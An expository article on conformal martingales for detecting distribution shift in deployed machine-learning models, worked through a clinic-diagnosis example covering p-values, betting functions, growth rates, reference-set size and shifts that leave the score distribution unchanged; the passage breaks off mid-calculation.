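# Which distribution shifts a conformal martingale can detect

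## What a conformal martingale tests, and the kinds of distribution shift

A conformal martingale is a statistical test of whether order matters in data that arrive one observation at a time. It outputs a running number, the evidence, which starts at 1 and rarely grows large if order makes no difference. When the source of the data changes partway through, later observations differ from earlier ones, so order starts to matter and the evidence can grow by many orders of magnitude. Vovk, Nouretdinov and Gammerman introduced the method in *Testing Exchangeability On-Line* (2003). Vovk's *Testing Randomness Online* (2021) gives the modern statement and mentions the method's use in a Microsoft Azure module that looks for anomalies in time series.

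The main application is monitoring machine-learning models after deployment. Consider a classifier in a walk-in clinic, an example adapted from Vovk's *Testing for concept shift online* (2020). The classifier takes a patient's age and symptoms and outputs a probability for each of three diagnoses: cold, flu and Covid-19. A laboratory later supplies the true diagnosis. Over a year the clinic's patients may become older, flu may spread in winter, and a health authority may redefine what counts as a case. Any of these changes can make the classifier less accurate, and the clinic may not be monitoring for them. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for surveillance after deployment.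 If the clinic runs a conformal martingale on its stream of patients, the way the test reduces each patient to a number determines which of these changes would raise the evidence.

### The hypothesis of exchangeability

Write $Z_n = (X_n, Y_n)$ for the $n$th observation, where $X_n$ is the input (age and symptoms) and $Y_n$ the label (the diagnosis). The observations $Z_1, \dots, Z_N$ are exchangeable if, for every permutation $\pi$ of the numbers from 1 to $N$,

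$$(Z_{\pi(1)}, \dots, Z_{\pi(N)}) \text{ has the same joint distribution as } (Z_1, \dots, Z_N).$$

In words, every ordering of the observations is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution (independent and identically distributed, or IID) have this property. The cards in a shuffled deck also have it, but they are not independent, since the ace of spades cannot appear again once it has appeared.

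For an infinite stream, exchangeability and the IID assumption are nearly equivalent. By de Finetti's theorem, under a very mild condition on the space of observations, every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of IID sequences, meaning that it behaves as if one distribution were picked at random and every observation were then drawn independently from it. *Retrain or not retrain* (Vovk, Petej and colleagues, 2021) therefore treats a test of exchangeability as a test of the IID assumption, but adds that the difference matters for finite data. Shuffling a dataset makes it exchangeable but not necessarily IID.

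Exchangeability can also fail when no distribution has changed. Vovk's 2020 note gives the example of handwritten letters from an English text, where a "u" almost always follows a "q". The handwriting and the letter frequencies may be stable, but the order of the letters is far from arbitrary. A high martingale value is therefore evidence against exchangeability, and a change in distribution is only one possible cause.

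### From observations to p-values

The test requires a nonconformity score, a number $\alpha_i$ that grows with how unusual observation $Z_i$ is compared with a set of others. For the clinic, one such score is 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true diagnosis. If the classifier gave flu a probability of 0.9 and the patient had flu, the score is 0.1. Nearly any learning algorithm can produce a score. For images of handwritten digits, Vovk divides the distance from an image to the closest image with the same label by the distance to the closest image with a different label. An image whose nearest neighbour has a different label gets a score above 1. Other scores don't use the label, such as the distance from an input to the nearest input in the training data.

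Reordering the observations must reorder the scores in the same way and change nothing else, so that an observation's score never depends on its place in the sequence. Under this condition, if the observations are exchangeable, the scores are too. Independence is not preserved, as an example from Vovk shows. Suppose ten numbers are drawn independently, and each gets a score of 1 if it is at least the median of the other nine and 0 otherwise. Exactly five scores will always equal 1, whereas ten independent fair coin flips give exactly five heads only about a quarter of the time. A test built on scores can therefore safely rely on their exchangeability, but not on their independence.

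The conformal p-value is the rank of the newest score among the scores so far, scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Let $k_n$ be how many of the first $n$ scores are greater than $\alpha_n$, and $e_n$ how many are equal to it, counting $\alpha_n$ itself. Then

$$p_n = \frac{k_n + \theta_n e_n}{n}.$$

Here $\theta_n$ is a random number drawn uniformly from $[0,1]$. The random number breaks ties, and the literature calls p-values of this form "smoothed". A small p-value means an unusual observation. (In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk and colleagues work with conformity scores, for which low values are the unusual ones, and so they count the scores below $\alpha_n$ instead of those above it.)

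Suppose the first four patients had scores of 0.10, 0.40, 0.70 and 0.25, and the fifth has a score of 0.40. One score, 0.70, is greater. Two scores equal 0.40: the second patient's and the fifth patient's own. With $\theta_5 = 0.3$,

$$p_5 = \frac{1 + 0.3 \times 2}{5} = 0.32.$$

With other values of $\theta_5$, $p_5$ could have been anywhere between 0.2 and 0.6. If the fifth score had been 0.95, no score would have exceeded it and only the fifth score itself would have equalled it, so the p-value would have been $0.3/5 = 0.06$.

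The same five scores show why exchangeability makes the p-value uniform. If all orderings are equally probable, each of the five patients is equally likely to have arrived last. The last score is then 0.70 with probability 1/5, which puts $p_5$ between 0 and 0.2. It is 0.40 with probability 2/5, which puts $p_5$ between 0.2 and 0.6. It is 0.25 with probability 1/5, which puts $p_5$ between 0.6 and 0.8, and 0.10 with probability 1/5, which puts $p_5$ between 0.8 and 1. The probability that $p_5$ falls in each of these ranges equals the range's length.

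Successive p-values are also independent, which we can show by working backwards from the last patient. Given only the five scores and not their order, $p_5$ is uniform. Once we also know which patient came last, the other four are still in random order whatever the value of $p_5$, so $p_4$ is uniform too, and the same argument continues down to the first patient. Under exchangeability, then, $p_1, p_2, \dots$ are independent draws from the uniform distribution on $[0,1]$, whatever the data distribution and the score. A poor score therefore does not cause false alarms, but it can leave the p-values looking uniform after the data have changed.

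### Bets and the false-alarm bound

The test turns p-values into evidence by means of a fair game. Before each observation a bettor chooses a betting function $f_n$, a non-negative function on $[0,1]$ whose integral is 1, and the choice may depend on the earlier p-values. When $p_n$ arrives, the bettor's capital is multiplied by $f_n(p_n)$. From a starting capital of 1, the evidence after $n$ observations is

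$$S_n = f_1(p_1)\, f_2(p_2) \cdots f_n(p_n).$$

If the p-values are independent and uniform, the expected capital after the next bet equals the present capital:

$$\mathbb{E}(S_n \mid p_1, \dots, p_{n-1}) = S_{n-1} \int_0^1 f_n(u)\, du = S_{n-1}.$$

A process with this property is a martingale, hence the name of the method.

The simplest betting function in *Inductive Conformal Martingales for Change-Point Detection* (Volkhonskiy, Burnaev and colleagues, 2017) multiplies the evidence by 1.5 when the p-value is below 0.5 and by 0.5 otherwise. The clinic's fifth patient, with a p-value of 0.32, would multiply the evidence by 1.5. Twelve p-values below 0.5 in a row would raise it from 1 to about 130. When nothing is wrong, however, high and low p-values are about equally common, and each pair of one high and one low multiplies the evidence by $1.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. The evidence therefore shrinks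 towards zero on a typical run, but its expected value remains 1 because a few very improbable runs reach very high values.

An inequality that Jean Ville published in 1939, $\mathbb{P}(\exists n : S_n \ge c) \le 1/c$ for every $c > 1$, limits the probability of those runs. Under exchangeability, the evidence has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever reaching 100. Because this bound covers all times together, the clinic can check the evidence after every patient, for years, without raising the chance of a false alarm above 1%. The bound is higher when several martingales run side by side. Vovk and colleagues consider retraining a model as soon as any one of three martingales passes 100, which raises the bound to 3%.

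This guarantee requires the bettor to give up information. Vovk points out that if the bettor saw all the data, the only processes of this kind that stay fair under every exchangeable distribution would be constant, so the bettor could not profit. Useful bets become possible when the bettor sees only the ranks, with some random tie-breaking, because the ranks have a known distribution under exchangeability even when the distribution of the data is unknown. But the test cannot use anything the ranks leave out. Its growth rate, the expected rise in log evidence per observation, depends on the data only through the p-values.

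### Online and inductive versions, growing and fixed reference sets

The original, online conformal martingale adds each new observation to the set against which it measures the others, and it recomputes every score at every step. This is slow with a large model, which may need retraining after each patient. The inductive conformal martingale of Volkhonskiy and colleagues avoids this recomputation by fixing the score in advance on separate training data. The clinic's score is of this type because the classifier is already trained and a patient's score never changes afterwards.

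Even when the score is fixed, we must choose which scores to rank a new one against. Volkhonskiy and colleagues rank it among all the scores in the stream so far, so their reference set grows even though their score is fixed. The p-values are then independent and uniform under exchangeability, and the guarantee holds exactly. After a change, however, new observations enter the reference set and make later ones look ordinary. If the clinic's patients change after the 200th, then by the 400th half of the reference set consists of patients of the new kind. Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, note that this contamination does the most harm when the change comes early.

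If the distribution changes before the first observation, the whole stream is exchangeable. A test that compares the stream only with itself then cannot detect the change, even if every patient differs from those in the training data. Vovk and colleagues address this by placing held-out data from the old distribution at the start of the stream, so that the change occurs within it.

The alternative is a fixed reference set: the clinic sets aside, say, 1,000 scores from before deployment and ranks every new patient against those alone. No contamination can occur, but the p-values stop being independent, because they all share the same reference scores, with whatever peculiarities those happen to have. Kuang and Xia work out the dependence exactly. With $n$ reference scores there are $n+1$ slots into which a new score can fall, and if $N_j$ earlier scores fell into slot $j$, the $t$th new score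 falls there with probability

$$\frac{1 + N_j}{n + t}.$$

With four reference scores, the first patient falls into each of the five slots with probability 1/5. If that patient scores higher than all four, the second patient also does so with probability 2/6, or 1/3, and falls into each of the other slots with probability 1/6, because the first patient's high rank suggests that the four reference scores happened to be low. A bettor who kept assuming uniform ranks could exploit that accident and grow rich even if the data never changed, and the false-alarm bound would no longer hold.

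Researchers have repaired this in two ways. Kuang and Xia replace the uniform probabilities with the exact ones above, which restores a true martingale. Shaer and colleagues (2026) keep the simpler p-values and reduce the return on each bet by enough to cover the likely error in the reference set. Their bound has an extra term for the chance $\delta$ that the error is larger than this reduction covers. With an alarm level of 1 in 100 and $\delta = 0.05$, the overall probability of a false alarm can be as high as $0.01 + 0.99 \times 0.05$, or nearly 6 in 100. *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times* (Liu, Prinster and Orabona, 2026) builds on this second method.

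### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

A distribution shift is any change in the joint distribution of inputs and labels. The usual classification rests on the two ways of factoring that distribution:

$$P(X, Y) = P(X)\, P(Y \mid X) = P(Y)\, P(X \mid Y).$$

Covariate shift is a change in $P(X)$ while $P(Y \mid X)$ stays the same. For example, the clinic's patients become older when a retirement home opens next door, but a patient of a given age with given symptoms is as likely to have flu as before.

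Label shift is a change in $P(Y)$ while $P(X \mid Y)$ stays the same. For example, flu becomes more common in winter, but its symptoms don't change.

In concept shift, $P(Y \mid X)$ changes. For example, the health authority issues a new case definition, and patients who would have been diagnosed with flu now receive a different diagnosis for the same symptoms.

Authors define the last term differently. Dolin and colleagues call it concept drift and also require that $P(X)$ stay the same. Vovk, in the 2020 note, uses "concept shift" for a change in $P(X \mid Y)$, as when a new variant of Covid-19 causes different symptoms. He is considering problems where the label causes the input, as a disease causes its symptoms, so $P(X \mid Y)$ describes the mechanism and a change in it means that the disease itself has changed.

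The categories are not fully separate, because the two factorizations describe the same distribution. Suppose that 80% of flu patients and 20% of other patients have a fever, and that the share of patients with flu rises from 10% to 30%. This is a pure label shift, but it also changes $P(X)$ and $P(Y \mid X)$. The share of patients with a fever rises from 26% to 38%, and the probability that a feverish patient has flu rises from 31% to 63%. "Label shift" is still the informative name, because the change in $P(Y)$ explains the other changes. A shift can also be both a covariate shift and a label shift. If every flu patient had a fever and nobody else did, a rise in flu would leave both $P(Y \mid X)$ and $P(X \mid Y)$ unchanged, which satisfies both definitions. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) removes this overlap by requiring that $P(X \mid Y)$ change in a covariate shift.

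Real shifts often mix the kinds. In January the clinic may see more flu, older patients and a new strain at once. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports the criticism that assuming only covariate shift, or only label shift, is too narrow for common tasks, and studies shifts that amount to one followed by the other. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) splits a general shift into a change in $P(x)$ followed by a change in $P(y \mid x)$, and estimates how much of the loss in accuracy is due to each. This split cannot be done with the inputs alone. Dolin and colleagues point out that tests for covariate shift assume $P(Y \mid X)$ has not changed, which in practice one can seldom verify without a separate test.

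An ordinary conformal martingale needs no such assumption, because any of these shifts breaks exchangeability if it happens partway through the stream. For the same reason, its value does not show which factor changed. If the clinic's martingale passes 100 in January, the staff know that the order of their patients matters, but they still have to find out whether the cause is the season, the retirement home or the new strain.

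## How a change in score distribution becomes evidence

A conformal martingale uses the data only through the p-values, so a shift raises the evidence only if it changes the scores and the betting function assigns high values to the resulting p-values. Suppose, for example, that the clinic measures each patient's temperature and height in standard units, and that among its usual patients the two are independent draws from N(0,1), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A new strain of flu then raises the average temperature by one standard deviation, so temperature now follows N(1,1) while height still follows N(0,1).

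Two assumptions keep the first calculations simple. The score is fixed and continuous, so ties have probability zero, and the reference set is fixed and so large that ranking a score against it gives the score's exact quantile in the old distribution.

### The density of the p-values after a shift

Let $g_0$ be the density of the scores before the change and $g_1$ the density afterwards, with cumulative distribution functions $G_0$ and $G_1$. The p-value of a new score $\alpha$ is the fraction of old scores above it, $p = 1 - G_0(\alpha)$. Write $a(u)$ for the score that a fraction $u$ of the old scores exceed. The p-value is at most $u$ exactly when the score is at least $a(u)$, so after the change

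$$\mathbb{P}(p \le u) = 1 - G_1(a(u)).$$

Since $a'(u) = -1/g_0(a(u))$, differentiating gives the density of the p-value:

$$q(u) = \frac{g_1(a(u))}{g_0(a(u))}.$$

The density of the p-values at $u$ is therefore the new score density divided by the old one, both evaluated at the score that corresponds to $u$. If the two densities are equal everywhere, the ratio is 1 and the p-values remain uniform.

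If the clinic uses temperature itself as the score, the ratio at temperature $x$ is $e^{x - 1/2}$. A p-value of 0.05 corresponds to $x = 1.645$, where the ratio is 3.1, so p-values near 0.05 become about three times as common as before. At a p-value of 0.5 the density falls to 0.61, and at 0.95 it falls to 0.12. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas (2026), in *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales*, use this relation in the opposite direction, to estimate the unknown ratio of score densities from a histogram of ranks. (Their p-values run the other way, so that a low score has a low p-value.)

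The p-values depend only on the order of the scores, so converting the temperatures to another scale doesn't change them. Reversing the sign of the score turns each $p$ into $1-p$, which moves the change from small p-values to large ones but preserves its size.

### The growth rate and its upper bound

If the clinic bets with the function $f$ at every step, its growth rate after the change is the average of $\log f(p)$ over the density $q$. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales*, split this average into two parts:

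$$\int_0^1 q(u) \log f(u)\, du = \int_0^1 q(u) \log q(u)\, du - \int_0^1 q(u) \log \frac{q(u)}{f(u)}\, du.$$

The last integral is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of $q$ from $f$, written $D(q \,\|\, f)$, which is the average log ratio of $q$ to $f$ when $q$ generates the data. It is never negative and is zero only when the densities agree, so the best betting function is $q$ itself. Vovk (2019), in *Testing randomness*, derives the same result and identifies it as a continuous version of Kelly gambling, the strategy that maximizes the expected logarithm of a gambler's capital.

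With the best bet, only the first integral remains. Substituting $u = 1 - G_0(\alpha)$ turns it into an integral over scores:

$$\int_0^1 q(u) \log q(u)\, du = \int g_1(\alpha) \log \frac{g_1(\alpha)}{g_0(\alpha)}\, d\alpha = D(g_1 \,\|\, g_0).$$

The growth rate of any fixed bet is thus $D(g_1 \,\|\, g_0) - D(q \,\|\, f)$. The first term depends only on the score and the shift. The second is the growth lost by betting with the wrong function.

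Reducing a patient's whole record to one score can lose information. Let $P_0$ and $P_1$ be the distributions of the full data before and after the change. The divergence between them splits as follows:

$$D(P_1 \,\|\, P_0) = D(g_1 \,\|\, g_0) + \mathbb{E}_1\!\left[ D\big(P_1(\cdot \mid \alpha) \,\|\, P_0(\cdot \mid \alpha)\big) \right],$$

where $\mathbb{E}_1$ is the average over the new scores. The last term measures how far new patients still differ from old patients with the same score. Because it cannot be negative,

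$$D(g_1 \,\|\, g_0) \le D(P_1 \,\|\, P_0).$$

This is the data-processing inequality: no function of the data can separate two distributions better than the data themselves. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove the version for conformal p-values, which also covers scores with ties. Equality holds exactly when the score determines the likelihood ratio, the density of the observation under $P_1$ divided by its density under $P_0$. Statisticians call such a score sufficient for telling the two distributions apart.

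A sufficient score can still be impractical. Any score that gives each observation its own value is sufficient, and the theory of Bhattacharyya and Ramdas uses such scores. For example, the clinic could interleave the digits of the two measurements, so that a temperature of 1.37 and a height of 0.52 become 10.3572. In principle this number keeps all the information in both measurements, but the density of its p-values would jump up and down across the interval, and a bettor would need very many observations to learn it.

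Ranking the scores need not lose much evidence. *Conformal testing in a binary model situation* (2021) considers a stream of zeros and ones in which the frequency of ones rises from 10% to 40%. The best conformal martingale, designed with knowledge of the true distribution, ended at about $10^{256}$. A benchmark based directly on likelihood ratios ended more than 1,000 times higher, a difference of only about three orders of magnitude out of more than 250.

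### Three scores for the same shift

If the clinic scores patients by temperature, the log of the density ratio is $x - \tfrac12$. The new temperatures average 1, so the best growth rate is 0.5 nats per patient. This is also the divergence between the full data distributions, because the unchanged distribution of heights cancels out of the likelihood ratio. Reaching evidence of 100 requires $\ln 100 \approx 4.6$ nats, or about 9 patients at this rate.

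Now suppose the score is the distance of the temperature from the old average, $|x|$, which treats fever and low temperature as equally unusual. At distance $a$ the density ratio is

$$\frac{g_1(a)}{g_0(a)} = e^{-1/2} \cosh a,$$

and the growth rate is the average of $\log \cosh X$ over N(1,1), minus one half. This comes to about 0.16 nats, so the clinic needs about 28 patients. The missing 0.34 nats were in the sign. Among old patients whose temperature is one standard deviation from the average, half are above it. Among new patients at the same distance, 88% are above it, and the score discards that difference.

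With height as the score, the density ratio is 1 everywhere, so the p-values stay uniform and the best growth rate is zero. Adding more patients does not help detect the shift.

The figures of 9 and 28 assume that the clinic knows the ideal bet and that the evidence is at 1 when the change occurs. They are also averages. With temperature as the score, each patient adds an amount with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 to the log evidence. After 9 patients, the log evidence has mean 4.5 and standard deviation 3, so the evidence is above 100 in just under half of all runs and still below 1 in about 1 in 15. The average time to reach 100 is slightly longer than 9 patients because the evidence usually overshoots 100 when it crosses it.

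### A blind score and a poor bet

If the evidence stays low after a real change, the cause may be the score or the betting function. A score cannot detect a shift that leaves the score's distribution unchanged, as in the height example. If the distribution of the p-values has changed, the betting function may be a poor match for that change, so its bets do not make the martingale grow.

The power bet, $f(p) = \varepsilon p^{\varepsilon - 1}$ with $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1, is an old and common choice that increases the martingale only when the p-value is small. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ it equals $1/(2\sqrt{p})$, which is above 1 only when $p$ is below 0.25. Suppose the average temperature falls by one standard deviation while the clinic still scores patients by temperature, with high values counted as unusual. The new patients look more ordinary than the old ones, so their p-values gather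 near 1. The divergence is again 0.5 nats, so the score is as informative as before, but the power bet now loses.

| Bet, with temperature as the score | Average rises by 1 | No change | Average falls by 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal bet for a rise | +0.50 | −0.50 | −1.50 |
| Power bet, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ | +0.42 | −0.19 | −0.51 |
| 1.5 if $p < 0.5$, otherwise 0.5 | +0.23 | −0.14 | −0.52 |

The entries are growth rates in nats per patient. When temperatures rise, the power bet is nearly as good as the ideal bet, needing about 11 patients instead of 9. When temperatures fall, the power bet loses evidence faster than it would if they had stayed the same. The ideal bet for a rise loses evidence even faster, because it favors one direction most heavily.

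Data sometimes become more typical over time. *Plug-in martingales for testing exchangeability on-line* (Fedorova, Gammerman and colleagues, 2012) gives the example of images made of ideal shapes with random noise added. If the noise diminishes, new images look more like others of their kind, and p-values cluster near 1. Vovk found a similar pattern in records of 740 absences from work at a Brazilian courier company, where large p-values were more common than small ones. Betting with a ten-bin histogram of earlier p-values raised the evidence to 100.5, while the same procedure on shuffled records ended at 0.008. Other settings gave higher values, up to about 3,400, but the false-alarm bound no longer holds if settings are chosen by their results on the same data.

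A bettor who does not know the direction of the shift can split the starting capital equally between two martingales, one with the power bet and one with its mirror image, $\varepsilon(1-p)^{\varepsilon-1}$. The combined evidence is at least half that of the better martingale, so splitting loses at most $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. In the temperature example, fewer than two extra patients make up for this loss, and the clinic can now detect both a rise and a fall. The Simple Jumper, described in *Testing exchangeability by pairwise betting* (2023), also covers both directions. Its bets have the form $1 + \varepsilon(p - 0.5)$, so they increase the evidence when $p$ is above 0.5 if $\varepsilon$ is positive, and when $p$ is below 0.5 if $\varepsilon$ is negative. With $\varepsilon$ between −1 and 1, no single bet can multiply the evidence by more than 1.5, so the growth rate cannot exceed $\ln 1.5$,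 about 0.41 nats, however large the shift.

Mixing helps only if the mixture contains a suitable bet. The "simple mixture" averages the power martingales over all $\varepsilon$ from 0 to 1, and all of them bet on small p-values. Fedorova and colleagues compared it with a learned bet, which uses the estimated density of the earlier p-values as the next betting function. On the first 1,000 examples of a dataset of satellite images, the simple mixture ended at 0.013 and the learned bet at $3.74 \times 10^{15}$. Both used the same p-values, so the score had captured the departure from exchangeability, but the simple mixture did not detect it because the p-value density had a second peak, where the power bets lost.

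Fedorova and colleagues also prove that a martingale with a learned bet eventually grows at least as fast as one with any fixed bet that is continuous and positive. The theorem requires the long-run distribution of the p-values to converge to a positive, continuous density, and the estimates to converge to that density. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas instead reorder the ranks so that the most over-represented ones come last, and then need to bet only on densities that increase over the interval from 0 to 1. They describe this as learning the score, but reordering doesn't change how far the ranks diverge from uniformity, so it cannot recover anything that the original score discarded.

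If the p-values remain independent and uniform after a change, no bet has a positive growth rate. Results that establish the best possible bet, such as the one in *An optimality property of the Bayes-Kelly algorithm* (2024), do not change this, because they hold the score fixed and optimize only the betting. A histogram of the p-values after a suspected change can help show whether the bet or the score is at fault. If the histogram is clearly uneven while the evidence stays low, the bet is poor. If it is flat, a different bet on single p-values will not help, although bets that use earlier p-values may still exploit a pattern in their order.

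Volkhonskiy and colleagues simulated data that changed from N(0,1) to N(1,1) at the 100th observation. They varied the score and the bet separately and compared average detection delays at a 5% probability of a false alarm. One score was an approximate likelihood ratio that used a guess centred on the correct new mean. The other was the average distance to the seven nearest training observations.

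| Bet | Delay with likelihood-ratio score | Delay with nearest-neighbour score |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 if $p < 0.5$, otherwise 0.5 | 14.0 | 33.5 |
| Density learned in advance from an example change | 15.2 | 34.4 |
| Density learned from the last 100 p-values | 33.1 | 65.3 |
| Average of the power bets at each step | 132.6 | 193.3 |

The nearest-neighbour score lengthened the delay with every bet, probably because it treats high and low values much alike, as the absolute value does in the temperature example. The worst bet lengthened the delay more than this score did. That bet averages the power bets anew at each step, which makes it a single fixed bet. It gains only when the p-value is below about 0.17, and it never moves capital towards the values of $\varepsilon$ that have done well. The simple mixture of Fedorova and colleagues averages whole martingales, so the successful ones come to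 dominate. The delays are not directly comparable with the 9 and 28 patients above, because these simulations used a growing reference set, which new observations gradually contaminate, and reset the log evidence to zero whenever it became negative.

### The cost of a small reference set

With $n$ reference scores, random tie-breaking spreads the p-value evenly over one of $n+1$ intervals of equal width. The density $q$ is therefore a step function with height at most $n+1$. Ding and colleagues prove a similar result for growing reference sets, where the density has as many steps as there are observations so far. The p-value reflects the new score's position among a few old ones, so it only approximates the score's true quantile.

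In the temperature example, with a single reference patient, we learn only whether the new patient's temperature is higher. The probability that it is higher rises from 0.5 to 0.76 after the change, and the best growth rate for the first new patient is 0.14 nats. With four reference patients, the five slots, from highest temperature to lowest, have probabilities of about 0.49, 0.23, 0.14, 0.09 and 0.05 instead of 0.2 each. The best growth rate is then 0.29 nats, still well below the 0.5 nats that a very large reference set allows.

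If the clinic keeps the same few reference patients, there is also a limit on the total evidence. Under exchangeability, every way of interleaving the $m$ new scores with the $n$ reference scores is equally probable, and there are

$$\binom{n+m}{n}$$

ways. The evidence of the ideal bet is the probability of the observed interleaving after the change, divided by its probability under exchangeability, so it cannot exceed this number. With one reference score the limit is $m+1$, and even the most extreme shift needs 99 new patients to reach evidence of 100. With four reference scores it needs at least five. With 1,000, one patient can be enough. A very large shift therefore suffers most from a small reference set, because the limit on each step becomes binding long before the divergence does.

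A small sample also makes it harder to place the bet. In a stream of zeros and ones where ones count as unusual and make up 10% of the old data, ones should receive p-values from 0 to 0.1, so the ideal bet gains when p-values fall in that range. If 12% of the reference observations happen to be ones, however, some new ones receive p-values between 0.10 and 0.12, and the bet treats them as zeros. *Validity and efficiency of the conformal CUSUM procedure* (2024) bounds this error with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample frequency is likely to stray from the true one. With 100 observations before the change, the frequency of ones is within 0.15 of its true value with probability at least 97.5%. Reducing that margin tenfold, to 0.015, takes 10,000 observations.

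### The cost of learning the bet

The ideal bet requires the new score density, which the clinic does not know in advance. A simple way to learn it is to divide the interval from 0 to 1 into $J$ equal bins and bet according to how often earlier p-values fell into each. Ding and colleagues add half a count to every bin, so that no bet is ever zero, and compare the result with the best fixed histogram chosen in hindsight. Over $N$ observations the learned bet falls behind by at most

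$$\frac{J-1}{2} \log(N+1) + C_J$$

nats, where $C_J$ depends only on the number of bins. The bound holds for every sequence of p-values. The cost of learning grows only logarithmically with $N$, whereas the gain from a lasting departure from uniformity grows in proportion to $N$.

The number of bins involves a trade-off. For the rise in temperature, the best two-bin bet grows by 0.26 nats per patient and the best ten-bin bet by 0.45, compared with 0.50 for the ideal bet. Over 100 patients, the ten-bin bet therefore gains about 19 nats more than the two-bin bet, but the eight additional bins also increase the logarithmic term of the bound by about 18 nats. Coarse bins are therefore sensible when the clinic needs a quick alarm, and finer bins become worthwhile when it can wait or when the density has several peaks.

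A more flexible bet can yield less evidence, even over thousands of observations. On 9,298 handwritten digits from the US Postal Service, where small p-values were common and the power bets suited the data, Fedorova and colleagues obtained martingale values of $2.0 \times 10^{10}$ with the simple mixture and $3.9 \times 10^{8}$ with the learned bet, a difference of about 4 nats. The loss mattered little there because both values are far above any usual alarm level. Learning was a much greater disadvantage in the simulations of Volkhonskiy and colleagues, where detection took tens of observations. With the likelihood-ratio score, a density learned from the last 100 p-values gave an average delay of 33 observations, because most of those p-values still came from before the change. Learning the density in advance, from one simulated stream with a similar change, reduced the delay to 15. That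 bet also worked when the actual shift was twice as large as in the simulated example, with a delay of 5 observations, but all the changes in the experiment were in the same direction.

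## Shifts that leave the score distribution unchanged

In the temperature example, height was useless as a score because the new strain of flu did not affect it. A shift can also change the quantities that a score uses, but if those changes cancel out in the score, no conformal martingale built on that score can detect the shift. Some of these shifts are harmless, but others make predictions much worse for some patients.

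### The condition for invisibility

Let $A$ be a fixed score function that gives observation $Z_t$ the score $\alpha_t = A(Z_t)$, and suppose that the observations are independent. A conformal martingale cannot detect a shift if $A(Z_t)$ has the same distribution before and after it. Hallberg Szabadváry (2026) proves this in *Information-Geometric Blind Spots of Conformal Test Martingales* as follows. The scores are independent because each depends on a single observation, and they share one distribution by assumption. They are therefore IID, even though the observations are not. IID scores are exchangeable, and exchangeable scores produce independent, uniform p-values.

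The argument covers every bet the clinic could compute from the scores, because the shift leaves the joint distribution of the whole score sequence unchanged. The p-values, bets that adapt to earlier p-values, the evidence and the time of the first alarm therefore all have the same distribution as they would without the shift. This also holds with a fixed reference set, where the p-values depend on one another, because the shift doesn't change that dependence. The probability that the evidence ever reaches 100 is still at most 1%.

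The proof requires independent observations, because a stream can keep the same score distribution and still follow a pattern over time that a suitable bet can exploit. Hallberg Szabadváry also states the converse for independent observations, that the p-values stay independent and uniform only if the score distribution stays the same.

Invisible shifts are easy to construct. Let $p_1$ be the density of the data after some visible shift, and let $g_0$ and $g_1$ be the old and new densities of the score. If the old scores fall only where new scores can also fall, the density

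$$q^*(z) = p_1(z)\, \frac{g_0(A(z))}{g_1(A(z))}$$

describes an invisible version of the same shift. Among observations with any given score, it agrees with the new distribution, but it restores the old frequencies of the scores. Hallberg Szabadváry proves that, of all the distributions with the old score frequencies, this one is the closest to $p_1$ in Kullback–Leibler divergence.

In the same paper, Hallberg Szabadváry carried out the construction with images. A classifier trained on handwritten digits was 92.6% accurate, and the score was the highest probability it gave to any digit. When a stream of handwritten letters replaced the digits, the evidence grew exponentially. Hallberg Szabadváry then replaced each digit in the test stream with a letter chosen at random from the five letters whose scores were closest to that digit's. The evidence now behaved as it had for digits. An attacker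 who knows the score could select inputs this way to avoid an alarm.

### Reflected errors in regression

Suppose the clinic also predicts each patient's blood pressure a week after treatment and scores the patient by the absolute residual $|y - \hat y|$, where $\hat y$ is the predicted pressure and $y$ the actual pressure. At first, 80% of patients have a higher pressure than predicted, by 2 mmHg on average, and 20% have a lower one, by 8 mmHg on average. Error sizes are exponentially distributed in both groups. The signed errors average zero, since $0.8 \times 2 - 0.2 \times 8 = 0$.

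Then every error changes sign. Now 80% of patients have a lower pressure than predicted, by 2 mmHg on average, and 20% have a higher one, by 8 mmHg on average. The density of the absolute residual $a$ is the same before and after:

$$0.4\,e^{-a/2} + 0.025\,e^{-a/8}.$$

The absolute residual therefore cannot reveal the shift. Nor can the usual summaries of accuracy, because the mean error, the mean absolute error and the mean squared error all stay the same. But the chance that a patient's pressure exceeds the prediction by more than 16 mmHg rises from about 1 in 3,700 to about 1 in 37. This makes the predictions far less safe if the clinic uses them to find patients at risk of dangerously high pressure.

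The signed residual $y - \hat y$ keeps the sign of the error, which the absolute value discards. With a very large reference set, the best growth rate for this score is 1.66 nats per patient, so the evidence reaches 100 after about 3 patients.

A reflection is only one way to hide a change in sign. Hallberg Szabadváry also considers jointly normal inputs and labels with a correlation of 0.8, and a score that depends only on the size of the residual. In one constructed shift, the average input moves by nine standard deviations and about 98% of labels fall below their predictions, up from half. The distribution of residual sizes does not change, and the evidence never rises enough to raise an alarm. Hallberg Szabadváry derived this shift from a detectable one that pushed the evidence above $10^{308}$, the largest number the software could represent.

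### Swapped error rates in classification

Suppose the score for the clinic's classifier is 1 if its most probable diagnosis is wrong and 0 if it is right. Half of the patients are older and half are younger. At first, the classifier is wrong for 5% of older patients and 15% of younger ones, and then these rates swap. Overall, 10% of diagnoses are wrong both before and after the swap, so the score distribution is unchanged and a conformal martingale that uses this score cannot detect the shift.

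If the clinic instead ranks each patient only against others in the same age group, the change appears in both groups. Among older patients, wrong diagnoses receive p-values between 0 and 0.05, and these become three times as common. The best bet multiplies the evidence by 3 when an older patient's p-value is below 0.05 and by $0.85/0.95 \approx 0.89$ otherwise. Among younger patients, wrong diagnoses receive p-values between 0 and 0.15 and become a third as common. There the best bet multiplies the evidence by $1/3$ when the p-value is below 0.15 and by $0.95/0.85 \approx 1.12$ otherwise. The growth rate is the average over the two groups:

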